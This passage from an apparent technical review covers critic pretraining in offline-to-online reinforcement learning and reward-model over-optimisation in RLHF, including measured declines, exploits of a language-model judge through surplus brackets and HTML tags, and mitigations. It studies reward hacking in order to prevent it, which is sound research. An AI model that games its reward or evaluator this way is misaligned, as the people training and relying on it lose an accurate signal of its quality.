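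Xu and colleagues train two policies against the same critic. A strictly constrained policy supplies actions for the critic's targets, and a mildly constrained policy acts. Because the second policy is never used in the targets, its deviations from the data can't affect the critic. They report that adding this approach to three existing methods improved results on simulated locomotion, a humanoid and 16 manipulation tasks. These results agree with those of Choi and colleagues, who trained a chain of policies and also kept all but the first out of the critic's targets. The acting policy still needs some constraint.

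Dong, Huang and colleagues change the policy's training data instead. Their method, proximal action replacement, gradually replaces the recorded actions that have the lowest estimated values with actions from a slowly updated copy of the policy. The cloning term then pulls the policy towards actions that the critic scores higher. The critic still trains on the original data.

The replacement has to be gradual. When the same team switched to the policy's own actions all at once on a Walker2d dataset, the critic's loss fell at first, then rose in large spikes. Their method therefore pauses replacement whenever the critic's loss is high. This check is useful, but a low loss doesn't show that the critic is right about actions outside the dataset. Dong, Huang and colleagues report consistent gains across several offline methods, so the critics were probably accurate enough near the data on those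 benchmarks.

### The drop when online training begins

Pessimism can also contribute to the drop in performance that often follows the switch to online training. Nakamoto and colleagues, who introduced Cal-QL in 2023, attribute this drop to the scale of the critic's values. Suppose the pretrained policy chooses an action worth 2, but CQL has pushed the critic's estimate of it down to −10. The robot then tries a different action worth only 1, and the real outcome raises that action's estimate towards 1. The worse action now has a much higher estimate, so the policy switches to it. The critic may have ranked the two actions correctly at first, but online training corrected only one of the two pessimistic estimates.

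Cal-QL addresses this by limiting how pessimistic the estimates can be. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, describe it as keeping the conservative values above the value of a reference policy, which can be the behaviour that produced the data. If the reference policy is worth 1.5 in this state, the pretrained action's estimate stays at 1.5 or higher, so an action worth 1 no longer looks better. An action worth 1.8 could still displace the pretrained one for a while, but the policy would still be better than the reference.

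WSRL, from 2025, makes the adjustment with new data rather than a different penalty. The pretrained policy first acts for a short warm-up period, and the critic learns from the results. Normal fine-tuning then begins, without the offline dataset. The warm-up data include the rewards that the pretrained policy's actions actually produce, which should bring the critic's estimates to a realistic level before the policy starts to change.

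Both methods start from a pretrained critic, but two papers from 2026 question whether this is worthwhile when a good pretrained policy is available. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning the same cloned policy with EXPO using a critic pretrained on the offline data and using a randomly initialised one. Across six simulated manipulation tasks, pretraining the critic brought little or no improvement, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Where it helped early, the advantage later disappeared.

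Their explanation is that the pretrained critic learns the value of actions if the pretrained policy continues afterwards, while fine-tuning requires their value under the improved policy. To test this, they trained a policy to nearly 100% success, fully trained its critic, and compared that critic with one from successful online training. They measured how often each critic rated the online-trained policy's actions above the pretrained policy's. The rates differed but were fairly close. Three ways of improving the policy further during offline training neither eliminated this difference nor raised later performance.

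This mismatch explains why the critic needs online data, but not why it does no better than a critic initialized with random weights, which presumably starts much further from the right values. The replay buffer may be part of the reason. It already held the offline data when fine-tuning began, so the random critic could learn from the same recordings immediately. Pretraining would then have saved only the time needed to fit them.

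Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with four other algorithms on eight groups of tasks. They cloned a policy, discarded any offline critic, and trained a new one on the offline data during a warm-up of 0.5% of the training steps. This matched or improved on the conventional procedure in most cases. The largest gain was on a puzzle task, where one algorithm's final success rate rose from less than 40% to about 70%. On the three Robomimic tasks, most results were about the same with either procedure.

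They also found that during online training on a three-cube task, the offline critic's values stayed low while the new critic's rose quickly. They attribute this to implicit pessimism, in which a critic trained mostly on failed or mediocre attempts learns low values even without a penalty, and bootstrapping spreads them. The values are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a policy that succeeds more often also has higher true values. Their comparison also changes the policy's pretraining, since the offline critic trains the policy in the conventional procedure but not in theirs. The experiment by Dong, Polonsky and colleagues isolates the critic's effect better, because both versions start from the same policy.

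Together with Patil and colleagues' finding that critics learned fastest from random weights, the two experiments are a fairly strong argument against pretraining a critic by default when a cloned policy already works and online data are available. They don't show that Cal-QL's floor is useless, because the pretrained critics had no explicit pessimism for a floor to limit.

The variety of actions the critic sees seems to matter more. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues trained several policies on the same demonstrations, let each act, and started fine-tuning with the pooled results. On average, this improved performance by 26% over pretraining the critic. A single cloned policy tends to repeat nearly the same action in each state, which gives the critic little basis for comparing alternatives. Every policy must act before fine-tuning begins, so the method can't help when the robot has only a fixed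 dataset.

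## Measurements of reward-model over-optimisation

To find where further optimisation starts to do harm, researchers need gold scores for many versions of a policy, and each score takes hundreds of human judgements. For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing training methods with simulated raters, crowdworkers judged responses to 805 instructions at $242 per model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judgements by using a second reward model instead.

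### An experiment with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the response with the higher gold score counted as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised the policy against one proxy at a time, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

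The response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred, so the labels contained no random noise. Any gap between the proxy and gold scores came from what the proxy had failed to learn. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, because random error alone would slow the gains without reversing them. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may still reward length in answers that are already too long.

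### Two curves and their peaks

The experiment measured the amount of optimisation by the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

On this scale, the gold score fitted one formula for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

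The starting policy has a score of 0, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold score. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast the score rises, and $\beta$ describes how fast the gains erode. Both differ between the two methods and between proxies. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty weight in earlier formulas.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N,

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

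One chart in the paper gives $\alpha/(2\beta)$ as the formula for the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R = \beta d$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-N peaks at $d = 2.5$ with a gold score of 1.25. The KL divergence there is 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 candidates under $\mathrm{KL} = \log N - (N-1)/N$. According to the formula, the whole gain disappears at $d = 5$, but reaching that distance would take about 200 billion candidates, so best-of-N becomes impractical to compute long before then.

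Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and its peak is more sensitive to the coefficients. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the score peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. Lowering $\beta$ by a fifth, to 0.4, moves the peak to a score of 1.79 at a divergence of 20.1. Lowering $\beta$ by a fifth in the best-of-N example, from 0.2 to 0.16, raises the divergence at the peak only from 6.25 to 9.8. A divergence limit that suits one reward model can therefore be far too tight or too loose for a slightly different one.

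Both curves are fairly flat near the peak. Going 20% past the peak distance loses about 4% of the gain for best-of-N and 2% for reinforcement learning. Going to twice the peak distance loses all of the gain for best-of-N and 39% for reinforcement learning. Stopping exactly at the peak therefore matters little, as long as optimisation doesn't continue far past it.

Gao and colleagues chose the formulas empirically, by trying several forms on their data. They say the one for reinforcement learning is probably wrong near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-N formula has better support. They settled on it using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted gold scores well in tests with up to 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

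### Why KL divergence is not a common yardstick

Best-of-N only chooses among the starting policy's own responses, and its divergence from that policy grows roughly with the logarithm of $N$. Reinforcement learning changes the policy repeatedly, and without a penalty its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. It needs much more divergence than best-of-N to improve the gold score, and it also diverges much further before that score starts to fall.

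A policy can also increase the divergence through changes that affect neither score, such as favouring one of two equally good phrasings. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the scores at first but eventually reached a higher gold score.

OpenAI's 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that, in the company's earlier work on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 candidates to reach the same divergence, so it applies little optimisation at ordinary values of $N$. The two methods would not necessarily produce equally good responses at the same divergence.

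### Proxy size, data, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation and led to higher peaks. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted all proxy sizes, while $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. The example above, in which $\beta$ fell from 0.5 to 0.4 while $\alpha$ stayed at 1, illustrates this.

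More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the data didn't lower the threshold. A proxy that guesses at random has a validation loss of 0.693, and one pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced this to 0.686. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as small ones to cross the threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention that some of their unpublished results contradict this.

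Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold score. In this experiment, the larger policy was no better at finding the proxy's errors. The experiment compared only two policy sizes, both small by current standards, so it is weak evidence about much more capable models. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may no longer hold once a policy can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

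Surprisingly, at a given KL divergence from the initial policy, runs with a KL penalty had a higher proxy score than runs without one, but no higher gold score. The penalty only made the policy stop diverging earlier, and stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence would have given about the same gold score. The other reinforcement learning experiments therefore used no penalty.

The penalty can still help by stopping the policy early when training would otherwise continue past the peak. But the result contradicts the idea that a penalised policy performs better at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues say that the result could depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy, so even their unpenalised runs were somewhat constrained.

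### Decline without a separate reward model

Some methods train a language model on human preferences without first fitting a reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It rearranges the solution of the KL-penalised objective, given earlier, to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

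Here $\beta$ is again the weight of the KL penalty. The last term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so the Bradley–Terry loss can train the policy directly:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same kind of decline with DPO, even though its policy never searches for responses that a frozen reward model overrates. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods: IPO, which replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared loss, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. They tried seven values of $\beta$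 for each combination of model size and method. The gold score was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a human-written one.

This share rose and then fell as the divergence increased. The smallest model declined almost immediately. IPO generally kept the divergence lower, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. At that point they had not seen any comparison twice, so repeated training on the same examples can't explain the decline.

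Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm a rise and a fall on the square-root scale but don't show which of the two formulas is correct.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss, which constrains the relative probabilities of the two responses in each pair but does not directly constrain the probabilities of all other responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain two comparisons of them with opposite results. The loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives those two equal probability. A policy with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 therefore has the same loss as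 one with 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, even though nobody has judged the third response.

They also trained a small network on sequences of three possible actions, using a single comparison between two sequences. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data and lowered the probabilities of both compared sequences. The experiment shows that this problem can occur outside language modelling, but it does not show how much of the decline in the summarisation models was caused by the problem.

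A DPO policy can also act as a reward model, predicting preferences from the formula for $r_\theta$. Among models of the same size, neither the accuracy of these predictions nor the training loss was clearly related to the quality of the summaries. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, so the two studies differ on how much one can predict from a validation set. For DPO, at least, developers have to judge generated responses to know when to stop training.

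### How the best result grows with preference data

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad and colleagues looked for one in 2026 using much larger models. Their theory, introduced earlier, combines a limit from divergence with a limit from data:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

As before, $K$ is the divergence budget, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of responses that suit a prompt. The two limits meet when $K$ is about $\log(pM)$, so their rule is to set $K$ in proportion to $\log(pM)$.

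With $p = 0.01$, for example, the KL budget $\log(pM)$ is 4.6 nats for 10,000 comparisons and 6.9 nats for 100,000. Best-of-N reaches these budgets at about 270 and 2,700 candidates. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore allows ten times as many candidates, but only 2.3 more nats of KL divergence.

The rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for choosing the first one, because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. For 100,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the upper limit stops rising at a divergence of about 7.6. Aouad and colleagues construct a policy to show that such gains are possible, but its guarantee stops growing at a divergence of about 1.5. The theory doesn't determine how much can be gained between these two values.

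The formula predicts a plateau rather than a decline. It gives an upper bound on what a policy can gain from the data, even if it uses the data perfectly. A decline happens when optimisation exploits a proxy's errors, and the theory doesn't describe those errors.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A separate 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Pairing the responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons and tested the proxies on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 responses each. For each amount of training data, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached with any number of candidates.

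The second optimisation method tested gives each of the 8,192 responses a weight proportional to $e^{\,b\hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the proxy score and a larger $b$ means stronger optimisation. This approximates the policy that KL-penalised training would ideally produce. In some runs, added noise reversed about a third of the labels.

They then fitted the peak gold gain with four curves, each with two free parameters. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that a curve explains, for four of the ten settings:

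| Proxy | Labels | Optimisation | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. Returns from additional comparisons diminish very quickly. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker. With exact labels, tests on the two larger proxies favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. The difference was not statistically significant with the smallest proxy, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy.

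A near tie was likely because the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. When scaled to match at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. They would separate only with far more data. With 100 times as many comparisons, the further gain would be 59% of that rise under $\sqrt{\log M}$ and 74% under $\log M$.

Aouad and colleagues also varied more than the number of comparisons. They increased $M$ by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. They processed 600 comparisons per training update, so the proxy trained on the smallest dataset received one update and the proxy trained on the largest received 500. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more varied prompts or longer training. Gao and colleagues found that repeated passes didn't help, which is evidence against training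 length as the main cause, at least for small datasets.

The fits describe the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so they support the rule for setting $K$ only indirectly. The experiment also involved no reinforcement learning. Both methods selected or reweighted responses that the reference policy had already written, which limits the divergence to about 9 with 8,192 responses per prompt. A trained policy can move much further from the reference policy and produce responses that such a sample would practically never contain. The researchers name policy training and real human preferences as the next things to test.

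### Over-saturated images

Over-optimisation is visible in the output of image generators trained on learned scores. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a generator trained to raise its score on HPSv2, a model that predicts which images people prefer. The score kept rising throughout, but image quality collapsed at around step 160, when the colours became severely over-saturated. With a different reward model, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

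The paper attributes the problem partly to the training algorithm, GRPO. For each prompt, GRPO generates a group of images, subtracts the group's average score from each image's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When all the images score about the same, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it turns tiny differences into large advantages. This may also be why the same division worsened Patil and colleagues' results in robot training.

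The evidence for the collapse at step 160 is how the images look. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds measurements by scoring one generator, Janus-Pro, with several models not used in its training. When an object detector supplied the reward, that reward rose steadily, but the generator's scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. Combining the detector with a preference score made the results more stable but didn't eliminate the problem.

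### Whether a gold model can replace people

A gold reward model is itself a proxy for human judgement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment covers only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. The same limitation applies to the work of Aouad and colleagues and to the GPT-4 verdicts in the DPO study.

Errors in the gold model can make over-optimisation look less or more harmful than it is. Gao and colleagues' gold and proxy models both used the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have made some of the same mistakes. If both overrate a response, the gold score rises along with the proxy score, and the experiment understates the harm. But the gold model also has to score responses unlike those in the human comparisons OpenAI trained it on. If it underrates good responses of an unfamiliar kind, the gold score can fall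 without any drop in quality.

In one of the paper's examples, the gold model gives a wrong answer a higher score than the correct one. The prompt is a riddle about something that is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 candidates was the correct answer, a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The published curves average over many questions, but those averages include errors like this one.

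Within the experiment, the labels express the gold score by definition, so the results still show that a reward model trained on limited comparisons can fail under optimisation even when its labels are perfectly consistent. It is less clear whether the peak would occur at the same divergence if people supplied the labels and judged the results.

Studies with human raters also find that quality rises and then falls as optimisation increases. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarise Reddit posts against a reward model fitted to human comparisons. They varied the strength of the KL penalty and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, labellers liked them less even though the reward model predicted further improvement,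 and eventually its predictions became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

The reward model had passed reasonable tests. A later version with 6.7 billion parameters scored a minimally improved summary higher than the original 82.8% of the time, while human evaluators preferred the improved summary 84.1% of the time. But the model was biased towards longer summaries. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators. A strong optimiser can exploit such a bias, although Stiennon and colleagues don't show that length caused the decline.

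Their final policies also show that a single divergence limit doesn't fit all cases. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy had a KL divergence of 18 from its starting point, well above the typical 10 in OpenAI's later post, but labellers still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time.

*AlpacaFarm* provides the most direct test of whether the choice of judge matters. Its researchers trained instruction-following models with PPO, best-of-N and expert iteration, which trains a policy on its own best-of-N responses. They ran the same comparison with three sources of preferences:

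| Source of preferences | Variability | Did the win rate eventually fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Human crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, with a quarter of training labels flipped | 0.43 | Yes |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 0.10 | No |

GPT-4 with one prompt agreed with human majorities about as often as another person did, but its variability, meaning how often a single judgement differs from the majority of three others, was much lower than people's. Its judgements misleadingly suggested that optimisation could safely continue. It also rated best-of-1,024 well above PPO, whereas human judges preferred PPO, with win rates of 55.1% for PPO and 50.7% for best-of-1,024.

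The researchers suspect that inconsistent human labels produce a worse reward model, which then fails sooner. In further tests, random label errors alone seemed enough to bring the decline back. But noise can't be necessary, because Gao and colleagues found a decline with perfectly consistent labels. With GPT-4's labels, the peak may have been beyond the range tested, since best-of-1,024 reaches a KL divergence of only 5.9. In either case, developers who choose a stopping point using a very consistent gold model may train too long when their real labels come from people.

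An average gold score can also miss a specific fault. Luo and colleagues point out that the usual test is whether the score falls, but in their robot experiment the success rate rose while failures involving the wrong drawer also increased.

Human raters aren't a perfect gold standard either. In an earlier project on summarisation, labellers rated the trained model's summaries highly, but the researchers considered them fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions and monitored their judgements. These labellers agreed with the researchers in 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

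## Ways to limit optimisation against a reward model

A frozen reward model keeps giving an overrated response the same high score, so developers have to take steps to prevent over-optimisation. They can limit changes to the policy, correct the score before the policy trains on it, or update the reward model during training.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty subtracts $\beta \ln r$ from a response's score, where $r$ is the factor by which training has raised the response's probability. With $\beta = 0.05$, a response that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.23 points. If the reward model overrates that response by 3 points, the penalty barely offsets the error. Raising $\beta$ to 0.65 would cancel the error, but it would also cancel a genuine improvement of 3 points, because the penalty depends only on probabilities. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail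 altogether when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained instruction-following models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, with and without a KL penalty. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward models and judged the trained policies against reference responses. Without the penalty, the policies won 12.8%, 21.7% and 44.2% of comparisons, in order of model size. With it, they won 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%.

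All of these runs also used early stopping, keeping the policy from the point where its measured win rate was highest. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty had only the same effect as ending a run early. Here the penalty helped even though the unpenalised runs stopped early too, so its value seems to depend on the training setup. Early stopping only prevented a loss for the smallest unpenalised policy, which finished with exactly the win rate it had before training.

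Early stopping requires a trustworthy measure of quality throughout training, and a stopping point found for one algorithm may not suit another. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained the same policy against the same reward model with PPO and GRPO. The gold score peaked at a KL divergence of 27 with PPO and 39 with GRPO, so a limit chosen for PPO would have stopped GRPO too soon.

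### A pessimistic alternative to best-of-N

In best-of-N, the number of candidates also sets the strength of optimisation. In Gans's example with three outputs, output C is the worst but has the highest reward, and it makes up 2% of responses. Best-of-4 gives an expected acceptability of 0.844. With 100 candidates, C appears 87% of the time and is selected whenever it appears, so expected acceptability falls to 0.466.

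Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N can get worse as $N$ grows and propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism that avoids this. It aims for the policy that maximises the score minus a $\chi^2$ penalty:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\, \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

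The constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A response's weight is proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds $\lambda$, whereas under a KL penalty the weight grows exponentially with the score. The algorithm draws candidates from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. Drawing more candidates brings the result closer to the target policy without making the optimisation stronger.

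With $\beta = 0.072$, Gans's outputs A, B and C receive probabilities of 0.954, 0.001 and 0.045, and acceptability is 0.877. A KL penalty of any strength achieves at most 0.862 in this example. The advantage comes from limiting how much more common the rare output C can become.

The method still depends on a good choice of $\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy again chooses C every time. The method also offers little protection when the reward model overrates responses that the reference policy often gives, since even a small increase in their probability can do harm.

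### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues change the direction of training without tying the policy to its starting point. They argue that reward-model errors often form narrow peaks, where a small change such as odd formatting raises the score steeply but hardly affects true quality. Gradient regularisation penalises steepness. With $L$ as the training loss, which is lower when the proxy score is higher, and $\phi$ as the policy's weights, it minimises

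$$L(\phi) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert \nabla L(\phi) \rVert^2$$

Calculating the gradient of the second term exactly would be expensive, so the algorithm estimates it by comparing gradients at two nearby points:

$$\nabla L(\phi) + \gamma\, \frac{\nabla L\big(\phi + \varepsilon \nabla L(\phi)\big) - \nabla L(\phi)}{\varepsilon}$$

The second point has a slightly lower proxy score. Suppose a policy has one weight, the score currently rises with a slope of 2, and $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. On a gentle hill, the slope at the second point might be 1.9. The regularised update is then $2 - 0.5 \times 0.1/0.1 = 1.5$, so the policy still climbs. At the foot of a narrow peak, the slope at the second point might be only 1.4, and the update becomes $2 - 0.5 \times 0.6/0.1 = -1$. The policy moves away from the peak, whereas an ordinary update would have climbed it.

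The supporting theory concerns pairs of similar responses. Suppose the true rewards of two such responses can differ by at most 0.5 points, so raters should prefer the better one at most 62% of the time. A reward model that scores them more than 3 points apart predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring one more than 95% of the time. If it does this for a tenth of the policy's response pairs, its Bradley–Terry loss is at least 0.022 higher than that of the true reward. Under further assumptions, a flatter optimum makes such pairs less likely.

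The proof assumes a Gaussian policy with continuous actions, so it doesn't directly apply to text. It also covers only steep errors. A reward model can give similar scores to similar responses and still be wrong about all of them. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might even favour a broad region of such responses.

In the instruction-following experiment, gradient regularisation without a KL penalty raised the three win rates to 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. The researchers also repeated the procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from its initial fine-tuning onwards, to obtain reward models of different accuracy. Gradient regularisation had the clearest advantage with the weaker reward models. With the most accurate one, a method called reference resets did slightly better.

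Reference resets keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. After two rounds, the ideal policy is

$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{2r/\beta}$$

which is also the ideal policy for a single round with half the penalty. In practice, no fixed penalty matched the results with resets when a 1-billion-parameter model learned to summarise Reddit posts. Resets raised its win rate, as judged by a gold reward model, from 62.2% to 78.1%. For the strongest of the four models tested, they made no real difference (82.5% without and 82.0% with resets).

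Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to implicit gradient regularisation. Within each round, the gradient shrank after the reward levelled off, and the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses also fell. This fits their theory, but both could also have fallen because training had settled, so the experiments with an explicit penalty are better evidence.

### Checkable answers and language-model judges

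Ackermann and colleagues also tested rewards that don't come from a model trained on preferences. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, one version of the reward used a rule to check the final answer and its format. In the other version, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters scored the answer's correctness from 1 to 5, with the true answer in front of it. The table gives accuracy on test problems in per cent, and the results for the smaller policy are averages over three runs:

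| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The judge was easy to exploit. Unregularised training reduced the larger policy's accuracy almost to zero, and policies earned high scores by adding surplus brackets and new HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this. The rule was much harder to exploit, and when it supplied the reward, the same kind of penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 percentage points.

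Gradient regularisation performed best in all four settings. The gains with the rule need a different explanation from the gains with the judge, because an answer checker rarely overrates a wrong answer. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains with the rule to a better balance between the format and answer parts of the reward. Without regularisation, the smaller policy concentrated on the format, which is easier to get right than the answer.

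They found something similar on MATH, a harder set of problems, where gradient regularisation raised final accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. Between training steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest fifth of problems fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without regularisation and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it. They describe the fall as a form of reward hacking, but it could equally be ordinary uneven learning, and the changes are small.

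### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they disagree about overrated responses. The combined score can be the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j(x,y) - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_j\big(R_j(x,y)\big)$$

Suppose three reward models give a good response scores of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and a bad one 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0. The bad response has the higher mean, at 2.5 against 2.0. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores, with $\lambda = 1$, lowers the bad response's score to 1.0 and the good one's to 1.97. As with critic ensembles, the penalty can't remove an error that all the members share.

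The two main studies from 2023 reached different conclusions about how well ensembles prevent over-optimisation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, extended the experiment by Gao and colleagues to noisy preference labels. Taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising disagreement between its members practically eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-N and improved performance by up to 70%. With PPO, the ensemble also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it, because their members make similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

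These findings are compatible. An ensemble removes errors that differ between its members, such as those caused by random label noise, so it should look most effective in an experiment that adds such noise. But if the preference data favour long or confident answers, every member can learn the same bias, however many there are.

Wang and colleagues obtained much weaker results. Their ensembles combined five reward models, each built on a different pretrained language model. Gold scores peaked at 0.94 for policies trained on the mean score and 1.00 for those trained on the disagreement-penalised score, while PPO with a single reward model reached 1.20. However, the ensemble members were smaller than the single reward model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of combining models.

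### Robust-regret training

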